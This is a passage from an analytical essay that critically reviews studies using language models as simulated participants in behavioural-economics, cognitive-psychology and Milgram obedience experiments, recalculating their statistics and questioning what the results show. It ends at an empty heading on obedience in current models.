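The authors then tested the fitted weights on games they had not used for fitting. In these two-stage games from Charness and Rabin, Person A either takes a fixed allocation or lets Person B choose between two others. In Berk27, for example, A can take (500, 500) or let B choose between (800, 200) and (0, 0). The authors drew 100 simulated participants per model according to the weights and had each play every game five times in both roles. For comparison, they also did 100 runs without a persona. The squared difference between the simulated and human shares choosing Left, averaged over games, roles and models, was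 0.182 without personas and 0.094 with the weighted sample.

Calibration reduced the root-mean-square error from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large. If human shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, always guessing 50% would give an error of about 29 points, so the calibrated participants may do no better than that guess. Calibration helped in 28 of the 48 combinations of game, role and model, hurt in 12 and made no difference in 8. The largest improvement was 89 points and the largest deterioration 42.

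Another difficulty is the choice of baseline. Without a persona, a model tends to answer a given game the same way nearly every time, so the share of its answers choosing Left is close to 0% or 100%, whereas people are usually split. Almost any mixture of personas that splits the answers will therefore reduce the squared error, whether or not it contains the right theory. The paper cites separate work by Manning and Horton in which personas with hobbies or favourite television shows did little to improve the fit. This partly answers the objection, but someone who likes gardening has no particular reason to choose Left or Right, so such personas may not split the answers at all. An equal mixture of the same three personas would have been a more informative comparison, because it would show what the fitted weights add.

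### The status quo in a safety budget

The test of status quo bias comes from a 1988 study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. It offers four ways to split a budget between car safety and highway safety (70/30, 60/40, 50/50 and 30/70), and the experimenter varies which one is the current policy.

Horton's GPT-3 participants showed status quo bias. The revision gives each of twelve beliefs to a car owner and a non-owner, making 24 simulated participants. Each participant chose under all four versions of the status quo on five models, for 6,999 choices in total.

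The authors fitted a model in which the odds of choosing a split are multiplied by e^β when it is the status quo. The estimates of β were 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.76 for DeepSeek, 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.32 for GPT-4o. If the four splits were otherwise equally attractive, making one of them the status quo would raise its chance of being chosen from 25% to 46% with GPT-4's estimate (e^0.93 is about 2.5, and 2.5 / (2.5 + 3) is about 0.46) and to 31% with GPT-4o's.

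Every model was biased in the same direction as people, but the size of the bias varied widely. The revision compares only the direction with Samuelson and Zeckhauser's result, so we can't tell which model is closest to people. In both pairs of models from the same company, the newer one was less biased. Two pairs are weak evidence of a trend, but if it continued, newer models would become worse at simulating people who have the bias.

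The 6,999 choices also come from only 96 different situations per model (24 participants under four versions). The paper reports standard errors of about 0.055 for β and mentions no adjustment for repeated answers to the same prompt. The direction of the effect is probably right, because it is the same in five models, but the precision is likely overstated.

### Hiring a dishwasher

The last experiment in the first draft came from Horton's own field experiment in an online labour market. He randomly assigned minimum wages to employers, and applicants who had bid below the minimum had to raise their bids. Employers hired almost as often as before but shifted substantially towards more productive workers, as measured by past earnings and experience.

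The simulated version asks the model to hire a dishwasher. One candidate has a year of experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour. The other has no experience and asks for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raises any lower request to $15, and the prompt requires the employer to hire someone.

With GPT-3, Horton reported that the minimum wage raised the hired worker's wage by $1.83 and their experience by 0.17 years, based on 360 observations. Before the minimum wage, the average hire earned $13.33 and had 0.67 years of experience. If GPT-3 gave the same answer whenever it faced the same pair of candidates, only one pattern of hiring produces these averages:

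| Experienced candidate asks | Hired without a minimum | Wage paid | Hired with a $15 minimum | Wage paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Experienced | $12 | Experienced | $15 |
| $13 | Experienced | $13 | Experienced | $15 |
| $14 | Experienced | $14 | Experienced | $15 |
| $15 | Experienced | $15 | Experienced | $15 |
| $16 | Inexperienced | $13 | Experienced | $16 |
| $17 | Inexperienced | $13 | Inexperienced | $15 |

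This pattern also reproduces the published standard errors and the share of variation that the regression explains, so it is very likely what happened. The entire effect on experience comes from the $16 row, where the experienced candidate costs $3 more than the other one without a minimum wage and only $1 more with it. GPT-3 changed its choice there, and one changed answer out of six gives the 0.17.

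Raising low wage requests to $15 would have increased the average wage by $1.67 even if GPT-3 had hired the same people as before. Only the remaining 17 cents of the increase comes from changes in whom it hired. The 360 observations are repetitions of twelve situations, so the statistical significance reported in the draft reflects how often Horton repeated them.

With a minimum wage, GPT-3 shifted toward hiring the more experienced candidate, as economists had discussed and Horton had found in the field. This makes sense because a minimum wage narrows the pay gap between the candidates. But a simple formula for how much an employer will pay for experience would give the same result.

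The revision is much broader, covering 43 models. Across them, the minimum wage raised the hired worker's wage by $1.31 and their experience by 0.08 years, or about a month, and both effects were larger when the prompt stated a typical wage. The wage effect is again weak evidence that employers reacted to the policy, because without any reaction the wage would rise by $1.00 for an employer who always hired the experienced candidate and by $2.00 for one who always hired the inexperienced candidate. The revision acknowledges that compulsory hiring makes a positive wage effect expected. The experience effect is informative, and its direction agrees with the field experiment. But the simulation cannot test the other half of Horton's finding, that employers hired about as often as before, because the simulated employer cannot leave the job unfilled.

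### Lotteries without risk

The revision adds a fifth experiment, the most ambitious because it addresses an ongoing dispute about human behaviour. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and that they avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses. One consequence is a "fourfold pattern" in which people overpay for a small chance of a gain and undervalue a large chance of one, with the pattern reversed for losses.

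Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether risk explains the pattern in how people value lotteries. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, of which, for example, 10 contained $25 and the rest nothing. In the lottery condition they would receive the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" condition they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Participants said how much each was worth to them, and the pattern was much the same for both. Since the mirrors involve no risk, Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from mistakes people make when a problem is complicated.

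In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. They found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and that these participants accounted for the similarity. Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that excluding them removes the pattern only in the median. Among the participants who made no errors, he still found it in the mean.

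Horton, Filippas and Manning gave five models both the lotteries and the mirrors, with 19 probabilities from 5% to 95% and amounts of $50. They used three personas, "very bad at math", "average at math" and "a mathematical genius", and a version with no persona, and collected 15,200 answers. In every case, lotteries and mirrors either both showed the fourfold pattern or both produced answers at the expected value. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku showed the pattern strongly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly answered with the expected value, and showed the pattern clearly only when the prompt called them very bad at maths.

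The authors argue that the models were not just repeating what they had read:

- Oprea's paper became widely known only in 2024, the mirror condition was new, and the simulation used probabilities and amounts that he had not used.
- Random noise would have tilted at least one of the fitted lines the wrong way, and none tilted that way.
- The capable models moved towards the fourfold pattern as their stated ability at maths fell, and the authors searched the literature without finding a well-established relationship of that kind.

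The argument about noise is the weakest. Suppose answers lie between $0 and $50, and one in four is a random number in that range, averaging $25. A 10% chance of $50 is worth $5 on average, but the mean answer would be 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 25 = $10, which is too high. A 90% chance is worth $45, but the mean answer would be $40, which is too low. Losses work the same way in reverse. This kind of noise produces the fourfold pattern every time and never tilts a line the wrong way. It is also close to what Banki and his co-authors say happened with Oprea's participants, whose data they call excessively noisy.

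This weakens the argument from the personas too. A model can connect "very bad at math" with wrong answers without relying on any published finding about maths ability and prospect theory, and if those answers land somewhere in the middle of the range, the pattern follows. A participant who is bad at maths might also misread a mirror as a lottery, which is the confusion that Banki and his co-authors propose, so the persona results don't favour either side.

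The authors concede that early drafts of Oprea's article may be in the training data. The journal's reference number begins with 2022, which suggests that Oprea submitted the article that year, and his manuscript of August 2024 predates the published version. But even a model that had seen none of these might give the usual lottery answer to a mirror, because it has learned from decades of writing about lotteries, which look almost identical to mirrors on the page. As the authors say, the variation across personas makes this less likely for the capable models, but it remains a good explanation for the two weaker ones.

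The paper does not claim to have settled the dispute and says that doing so needs human data. A simpler problem with using these models in place of participants is that, without a persona, the capable models often worked out the expected value. That is the right answer to a mirror, but most of Oprea's participants did not give it.

### Other attempts from 2023 and 2024

Economists and marketing researchers have used language models as participants in many ways. In *Using GPT for Market Research* (2023), Brand, Israeli and Ngwe had GPT-3.5 answer as hundreds of shoppers. Demand fell as prices rose, and estimates of what the simulated shoppers would pay for particular product features were close to those from a survey of real consumers. The second result is more impressive, because the idea that people like low prices is old. Horton and his co-authors trace it back to the Book of Amos. Leng,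 Sang and Agarwal (2024) also calibrated mixtures of simulated participants to human data. Capra, Gonzalez-Bonorino and Pantoja (2024) tried to simulate people from outside rich Western countries, but Horton and his co-authors call the results preliminary. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), Manning, Zhu and Horton had a language model propose the hypotheses as well as play the participants, in scenarios such as a negotiation and an auction.

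## Judgement problems, gambles and sentence reading

Rejecting $2 in the ultimatum game is not a mistake, since people can decide for themselves how much money they would give up rather than accept unfair treatment. But psychologists have also collected many problems that have right answers and that people regularly get wrong. Binz and Schulz used many such problems to test GPT-3 as if it were a participant.

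### Twelve vignettes

They started with twelve vignettes. In the Linda problem, described earlier, GPT-3 judged it more likely that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people usually give the same answer.

In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness, who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time, says that the cab in an accident was blue. People tend to trust the witness and forget how rare blue cabs are. The correct probability that the cab was blue is

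(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

and GPT-3 answered 0.4.

In Wason's card task, participants see four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only A and 7 can break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, while GPT-3 chose A and 7.

The Cognitive Reflection Test has three items, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to all three items.

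The appendix to the June 2022 preprint gives Binz and Schulz's prompts and GPT-3's answers:

| Vignette | GPT-3's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | Bank teller and feminist | Typical mistake |
| Cab | 0.4 | Correct |
| Does a large or a small hospital have more days with over 60% boys born? | About the same (the small one does) | Typical mistake |
| Which question best reveals why a boy is late for school? | The better question, in both versions | Correct |
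| Which medical test better separates two diseases? | The less useful test | Typical mistake |
| Wason's cards | A and 7 | Correct |
| Bat and ball | 10 cents | Typical mistake |
| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes; how long do 100 machines need for 100? | 100 minutes (it is 5) | Typical mistake |
| Lily pads double daily and fill a lake in 48 days; when is it half full? | 24 days (it is 47) | Typical mistake |
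| Which of two objects switches on a machine? | The right one | Correct |
| Which flowers cause an allergy? | The right ones | Correct |
| Would a poisoned man have died without one of his pills? | Right for all four cases | Correct |

GPT-3 therefore got six right and made the usual human mistake on the other six, so Binz and Schulz could describe all twelve answers as human-like. The twelve include correct answers to the cab and card problems, which most people get wrong, so GPT-3 gave the usual human answer to about ten. Three of the other four correct answers were to problems that researchers first used with young children, so most adults would presumably solve them too.

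The mistakes also vary in seriousness. In the medical problem, the patient has one disease with a probability of 0.8 and another with 0.2. A doctor who runs GPT-3's preferred test and then diagnoses the likelier disease will be right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the better test. The Linda answer is more serious because it is a logical error.

Binz and Schulz put little trust in the score, because GPT-3 had probably encountered many of these problems in training and small changes to them could produce strange answers. So they added four tasks with program-generated prompts, to ensure that the exact problems could not have been in the training data.

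### Choosing between gambles

The first task was a set of over 13,000 choices between two gambles, which other researchers had already given to people. Binz and Schulz measured performance by regret:

regret = expected value of the better option − expected value of the chosen option

For example, an 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected value of $3,200, so taking a certain $3,000 instead has a regret of $200. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 models did better than chance, but it did worse than people.

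They then tested six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people. Each test compares two problems and asks whether the preference shifts in the human direction. If p is the probability of taking the gamble, the measure is the difference between the two problems in ln(p / (1 − p)), called the log-odds ratio, and a positive value means the human bias is present. GPT-3 showed three of the six:

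- The framing effect, in which the same choice looks different when described as a gain or as a loss.
- The certainty effect, in which people prefer a guaranteed outcome even if it is worth slightly less on average.
- Overweighting, in which the difference between 1% and 2% matters more than the difference between 41% and 42%.

It did not show the other three: the reflection effect (avoiding risk for gains and seeking it for losses; the published article states this backwards), the isolation effect (ignoring an early stage of a gamble that both options share), and a weaker sensitivity to differences between large amounts than between small ones.

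The preprint's appendix also lists the choice probabilities, which give much more detail than the summary of three out of six. In the first version of the framing test, GPT-3 started with $1,000 and chose between gaining $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, it started with $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but people mostly take the certain $500 in the first and the gamble in the second. GPT-3 took the gamble with probability 52% in the first and 62% in the second, a log-odds ratio of 0.41. This counts as a framing effect, but GPT-3 slightly preferred the gamble both times.

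GPT-3 showed the certainty effect in one pair of problems but not in a second. In the second pair, the choice is first between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and then between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. People switch from the $3,000 option to the $4,000 option, but GPT-3's probability of choosing the $4,000 option fell from 28% to 22%.

GPT-3 did show a reflection effect in the simplest pair of problems. It gambled 28% of the time when the options were gains of $4,000 or $3,000, and 69% of the time when they were losses. When offered a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $5, it gambled 10% of the time, while most people gamble. When the same amounts were losses, it gambled 83% of the time, while most people choose to lose the $5. The reflection effect in the first pair and its reverse in the second probably cancelled out in the overall test.

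The isolation effect is the clearest case. Suppose a game ends with nothing 75% of the time, and otherwise gives the player a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Overall, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. People tend to ignore the first stage and take the certain $3,000. GPT-3 gambled 67% of the time in the two-stage version and 22% of the time when the prompt stated the overall chances directly. Its preferences changed a great deal with the structure of the game, but in the opposite direction to people's. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a researcher is testing GPT-3 for consistency or for the human bias.

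Newer models have not converged on human preferences either. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's experiments on five models and concluded that how much risk they took depended on the details of the scenario as well as on whether it involved gains or losses. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted choice models to nine language models. Prospect theory was the best fit for eight of them, but its loss-aversion parameter λ, the dollars of gain needed to offset a dollar of loss, was between 0.88 and 1.59. A classic estimate for people is 2.25, and a recent meta-analysis gives 1.96.

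A good fit to prospect theory therefore does not mean that a model shows the theory's best-known human bias. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares the risky choices of reasoning and conversational models, sensibly treats its fitted prospect-theory parameters as a summary of behaviour and does not claim that they describe the mechanism.

### Exploring, planning and causes

In the horizon task, the player can take the option that looks best so far or try the other one to learn more about it. Trying the other one is worthwhile only if enough choices remain to use the information.

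Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, which means deliberately choosing the option one knows less about, from random exploration, which means choosing more erratically, so that the worse-looking option sometimes gets picked. The four fixed choices at the start make it possible to tell the two apart. If the player has seen one option three times and the other once, picking the less familiar one counts as directed exploration. If the player has seen each twice, picking the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. People do more of both when they have six free choices left than when they have only one. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) found both effects in data from 1,392 people, so the human benchmark is unusually solid.

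GPT-3's average regret over the whole experiment was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. The difference is statistically significant, but the published standard deviations and sample sizes imply a d of only about 0.06. GPT-3 usually picked the option with the higher average. Unlike people, it did not adjust its choices to how many remained, and it showed no directed exploration. People started the long games with higher regret than GPT-3 but improved more, ending up about level with it. This is roughly what one would expect if people accepted higher regret early to gain information that they used later.

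*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) examines exploration with a different task, in which participants looked for potion recipes. Many people tested ingredients in the order shown on the screen, first with second, then first with third, and so on, and used this approach about 13 times on average. None of the models showed a similar pattern, even when the researchers approximated human memory by shortening the text the models could look back on.

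The two-step task tests planning. The player picks a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. There, the player trades with one of two aliens and may receive treasure. A player might pick the ship to X, land on Y by chance, and find treasure. A model-free learner would then pick the ship to X again, because it repeats choices that came before a reward. A model-based learner would switch to the ship to Y, which is more likely to return it to the planet where it found the treasure.

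GPT-3 behaved like the model-based learner. After an unlikely landing, it was less likely to choose the same ship again if it had found treasure, and more likely to if it hadn't. People mix the two strategies, so GPT-3 may have planned more consistently than they do. The preprint notes that this seems inconsistent with GPT-3's results on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where it always gave the quick, unreflective answer.

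Binz and Schulz tested whether GPT-3 could distinguish observing something from causing it. The prompt described 20 casks of wine that did or did not contain substances A, B and C. One version stated that A causes both B and C. In that case, if someone finds B in a new cask, A and C are probably there too, but adding B by hand gives no evidence about A or C. In the other version, B causes A and A causes C, so adding B should make C more likely, just as finding B does.

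GPT-3 made mostly sensible predictions in the first version and exactly the same predictions in the second. It seems to have ignored the stated causes, which would make its correct answers in the first version a coincidence. Binz and Schulz could discover this only because the original experiment had two conditions with different right answers. GPT-3 had answered all the vignettes about causes correctly.

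### A sentence with a missing comma

Aher and colleagues studied reading with the garden-path sentences described earlier. One of these, slightly shortened, is "While the student read the notes blew off the desk." Readers who take "the notes" as the object of "read" then have no subject for "blew". The sentence is grammatical because "read" does not need an object. It means that the notes blew off the desk while the student was reading something.

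Aher and colleagues took 24 such sentences from a 2001 study. Half have a verb that doesn't need an object, like "read". The other half have a verb that, without an object, means the subject does the action to himself or herself. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" (again shortened), Anna is dressing herself. Each sentence had a control with a comma after the first verb, which makes the right reading obvious. For each of the 1,000 names, the model judged whether the sentence was grammatical. The researchers also wrote 24 new garden-path sentences with controls, in case the model had seen the published ones.

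The results depended heavily on the model's size:

- The two smallest models usually called both kinds of sentence ungrammatical.
- The middle two rated the garden-path sentences as ungrammatical somewhat more often than the controls, but the differences were small.
- The largest, text-davinci-002, rated all 24 published garden-path sentences as ungrammatical more often than their controls, and the difference was large.

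The pattern was similar for the new sentences, which suggests that the model was not just repeating what it had read about the old ones. The only difference was which of the two kinds of verb was harder, and the human studies do not fully agree on that either.

The design doesn't show why the model objected to the garden-path sentences. They differ from the controls only in lacking a comma that most editors would insist on, so a model that had learned to spot missing commas would give the same answers without being misled about the meaning. The human studies measured misunderstanding instead, for example by having readers paraphrase the sentence.

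*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) avoided this problem by asking people and 31 models what sentences meant. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the question was whether the man hunted the deer, and the correct answer was no. The control sentence put the deer first. On sentences of the first kind, people answered correctly 13% of the time. GPT-5 did so 32% of the time with thinking effort set to low and 87% with it set to high. How closely a model resembles people can therefore depend on this setting.

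The human score is probably a little too low for a fair comparison. People saw each sentence one word at a time, for less than half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer. Late answers counted as wrong. The models received the whole sentence at once.

Across seven kinds of difficult sentence, most models, like people, did worse on the difficult version than on the control. The exceptions were the weakest models, which did badly on both, and the strongest, which did well on both. The smallest models tested by Aher and colleagues also failed to distinguish the two versions. If this generalises, models reproduce a human difficulty only within a certain range of ability, and will eventually improve beyond that range.

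A model may still help predict difficulties that people have and it does not. Ulakci et al. (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how memorable 45 garden-path sentences were when each followed a fitting or an unfitting sentence. The ratings were in line with how well 85 people later remembered the sentences. Here the models predicted the experiment's result rather than taking part in it.

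### Errors that disappeared

The clearest example of a human-like result disappearing as models improved comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Binz and Schulz had used only its three famous items. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used 150 new problems of the same types, such as one about bats filling a cave instead of lily pads filling a lake. They added 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. They gave the problems to a series of OpenAI models at temperature 0 and to 500 people, but excluded 45 of the people for using a language model or other outside help.

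| | Reflection problems: correct | Reflection problems: tempting wrong answer | Semantic illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The smallest and earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. As the models improved, they began giving the tempting wrong answer, and text-davinci-003 did so even more often than people. ChatGPT mostly avoided these errors.

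Part of the reason is that ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning before answering. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer, the GPT-4 version still got 88% right, so the written reasoning was not essential. Telling text-davinci-003 to use algebra raised its score only from 5% to 28%. Showing it two solved examples worked much better, raising its score on one type of problem from 2% to 92%. The researchers think ChatGPT's training data may have included many similar problems, and that further training with human feedback may also have helped. They consider size an unlikely explanation, because ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 was probably about as large as text-davinci-003.

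Aher and colleagues cite an early draft of the paper under the title *Machine intuition: Uncovering human-like intuitive decision-making in GPT-3.5*. The current version covers ChatGPT and calls the newer models hyperrational. Both descriptions were right about the models they covered, but text-davinci-003 and the first ChatGPT are both called GPT-3.5, so a result about "GPT-3.5" means little unless the researchers say exactly which model they used.

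*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the errors are not gone for good. The researchers gave two short reflection tests to 473 people and to simulated participants. One item asks how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The tempting answer is 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Each persona stated how reflective the participant was, on a scale from 0 to 4.

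All the simulated participants based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on both tests, including those whose persona described them as unreflective. Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, gave tempting wrong answers about 33% of the time on one test, almost exactly the human rate, and about 26% of the time on the other, compared with 41% for people. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro also made these errors, but less often.

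The matching average is less impressive than it sounds, because hardly any simulated individual looks realistic. On the test the researchers wrote themselves, between 49% and 82% of the simulated participants from these three models got everything right, compared with 8% of people. Most of the others got nearly everything wrong, whereas 69% of people scored from 1 to 3 out of 4. The persona also told the model how reflective to be, so its errors may come from playing a part. GPT-3 gave its wrong answers with no such instruction.

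These problems are a special case because people often get them wrong, so a model that gets better at them answers less like people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 experiments on everyday reasoning with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. The larger and newer models answered more like people, but were still far from matching them. On text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.

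## Milgram's obedience experiment

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, is harder to simulate than a vignette or a gamble because the participant has to act repeatedly as the situation gets worse. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 and ran the sessions at Yale University. Each man played the "teacher" in what he thought was a study of memory. The "learner" in another room was an actor, and the experimenter was also playing a part.

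The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The experimenter told him to shock the learner for each wrong answer and move up one switch each time. The shocks were fake. After the 300-volt shock, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter could use four scripted prods, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must go on".

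All 40 men went to at least 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts.

### Running the simulation

Aher and colleagues simulated 100 participants with text-davinci-002, running each once. They combined the ten most common surnames from each of five racial groups with both "Mr." and "Ms.", so half of the simulated participants are women.

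Every run begins with the same text except for the participant's name. The text is written as a record of what one participant, such as Mr. Lopez, did in a memory study at Yale. He receives five dollars, draws the slip of paper that makes him the teacher, and watches the experimenter strap the learner into an electric chair. The experimenter says that the shocks are extremely painful but do no permanent damage. Mr. Lopez then feels a sample shock of 45 volts and shocks the learner twice in a short rehearsal.

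After that the program works through 36 events in a fixed order. Thirty are wrong or missing answers, one for each voltage, and six are correct answers. At each event the program does the following:

1. It adds a few sentences that give the voltage and what the learner does. Up to 300 volts the learner picks an answer. At 315 and 330 volts he pounds on the wall instead, and from 345 volts he makes no sound.
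2. It adds the participant's name on a new line, and the model continues with a free description of what the participant does. The program keeps only the first sentence.
3. It classifies that sentence as "shock" or "not shock" with a second prompt, as described earlier.
4. It uses a third prompt in the same way to detect whether the participant has stopped the experiment. If the model gives that more than a 50% probability, the run ends.
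5. If the participant disobeys without stopping the experiment, the program adds the next of Milgram's four prods and repeats the event. A participant who still disobeys after the fourth prod ends the run.

Aher and colleagues added the third prompt after a pilot in which the model kept writing that participants had quit while the scripted text continued as if they hadn't. The addition was sensible, because the records made little sense without it. But free responses leave much to the researcher's judgment, since the rule for counting someone as a quitter directly affects the obedience rate.

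Some of the model's judgements of its own sentences are doubtful. In one run it wrote that Ms. Wagner pushed the "Red stop button" on the shock generator and classified this as stopping the experiment, though the opening text mentions no such button. The paper lists the last sentence from each of the 25 runs that ended early. In five, the participant only turns to the experimenter, as in "checks with the experimenter", which in Milgram's laboratory would have led to a prod. In two others, the participant is about to give the shock and the experimenter intervenes, which Milgram's experimenter never did. If all seven participants had gone on to 450 volts, the obedience rate would have been 82% instead of 75%.

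In the published record for Mr. Lopez, the program writes in the rehearsal that he gives the shock "and moves on to the next question". The model then produced the same sentence for all 20 wrong answers from 15 to 300 volts, changing only the voltage and its label. This may be the same tendency to repeat recent text that Binz and Schulz suspected in the horizon task, so his obedience up to 300 volts may have little to do with authority. All of Milgram's participants also reached 300 volts, but a simulation could match that part of the result just by copying.

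The text becomes more varied once the learner stops answering. Mr. Lopez sweats, panics, and at 405 volts gives one last shock and runs out of the room. The program doesn't count this as stopping, so at 420 volts the experimenter still tells him to continue, and he refuses until the prods run out. The model also writes that he can hear the learner's screams, although in the script the learner makes no noise.

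### Comparing 65% with 75%

In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants reached 450 volts, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percentage points. The observed difference of 10 points is barely more than one standard error, so these samples cannot tell the two rates apart. They can't show that the rates are the same either, because the 95% interval runs from about 7 points below the human rate to 27 points above it. Running more simulations would not help much. Even with an unlimited number of them, the 40 men alone would contribute a standard error of 7.5 points.

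The point at which people stopped is more informative. The table counts participants by the last shock they gave. The final column covers a second scenario, in which participants submerge a driver in water instead of giving shocks.

| Last shock or submersion | Milgram's participants | Simulated, shocks | Simulated, submersions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1st to 19th | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20th (300 volts) | 5 | 18 | 12 |
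| 21st | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 22nd | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 23rd to 25th | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 26th to 29th | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 30th (450 volts) | 26 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 100 |

In the shock simulation, 23 of the 25 stops came after the 20th shock, when the learner begins pounding on the wall, and 18 of those came immediately. People also began to stop at that point, which is the best evidence that the simulation captured something about the experiment. But Milgram's participants dropped out more gradually. Four heard the pounding, gave one more shock, and then stopped, which no simulated participant did. The simulated stops cluster where the script changes, mainly when the pounding starts and to a lesser extent when the learner goes silent. I suspect the model mostly reacts to new sentences in the text, whereas people also reacted to an unpleasant situation that kept going.

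The human obedience rate is also less reliable than its fame suggests. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes historical work arguing that Milgram refined his procedure until it produced high compliance. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, summarises an analysis of the original sessions by Kaposi and Sumeghy, who found that the "obedient" participants broke the experimental procedure more often than the "disobedient" ones (48.4% against 30.6%). Some read out the next question while the learner was protesting, which made another shock almost certain. The simulation could not reproduce this because the program controls the timing of the questions and the learner's behaviour. It can only match the overall obedience rate, which may not measure obedience very well.

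### A driver under water

GPT-3's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues wrote a substitute scenario. The participant believes he is helping a company find out which voices keep drivers awake. The experimenter straps a woman into a driving simulator and injects her with a drug that mimics extreme sleep deprivation. The participant reads to her, and whenever she drives dangerously he presses a button that briefly submerges her chamber in water. The experimenter says the suffocation is unpleasant but harmless in the long run.

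Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the exact match with the first simulation is partly luck, but the results are clearly similar. The model therefore produced the pattern without the words "shock", "learner" or "Yale".

The new scenario matches Milgram's experiment in most other respects. A random draw assigns the roles, an experimenter sits beside the participant, and the driver stops cooperating after exactly 20 submersions and falls silent after two more. The last prod is word for word the same. A model that had learned about the obedience experiment could easily apply that knowledge here. Aher and colleagues accept that some likeness is inherent in the test, and say that the scenario addresses the concern "at least in part".

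This scenario has no human benchmark. Each submersion is also the same as the last, whereas Milgram's voltages rose gradually. That escalation may well be part of why people obeyed, so real participants might obey at a different rate from the simulated 75%. In one record, a Mr. Tran "breaks character" before refusing to continue, which is odd for a participant who thinks the driver is really suffocating.

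### The ethics of simulating harm

Milgram deceived his participants, put them under severe stress, and did not clearly tell them they could withdraw. For such reasons, researchers can't repeat the full experiment today. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes the closest well-known attempt, by Jerry Burger in 2009, which stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner protests aloud. A simulation can continue past that point, which is a large part of its appeal.

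Aher and colleagues do not think this settles the matter. They mention a debate over whether torturing simulated agents is wrong, and say they knew of no law or ethics-board policy against it. They also worry that unpleasant simulations can harm the people who write and read them, and suggest that some should perhaps never be run, even if accurate. But they point out that an experiment on what to say to a suicidal person would lead to deaths if run on real people, and that a sufficiently faithful model might help researchers design safer and more effective protocols.

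I find the second argument appealing, but it holds only if the simulations are "faithful". Researchers could check the Milgram simulation only because Milgram had already run the harmful version on people. They would have no such check for an experiment that nobody is allowed to run, so a simulated result might be wrong in the cases where it would be most useful. It seems safer to use these simulations to find problems in a protocol than to estimate how people would respond to it.

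### Obedience in current models

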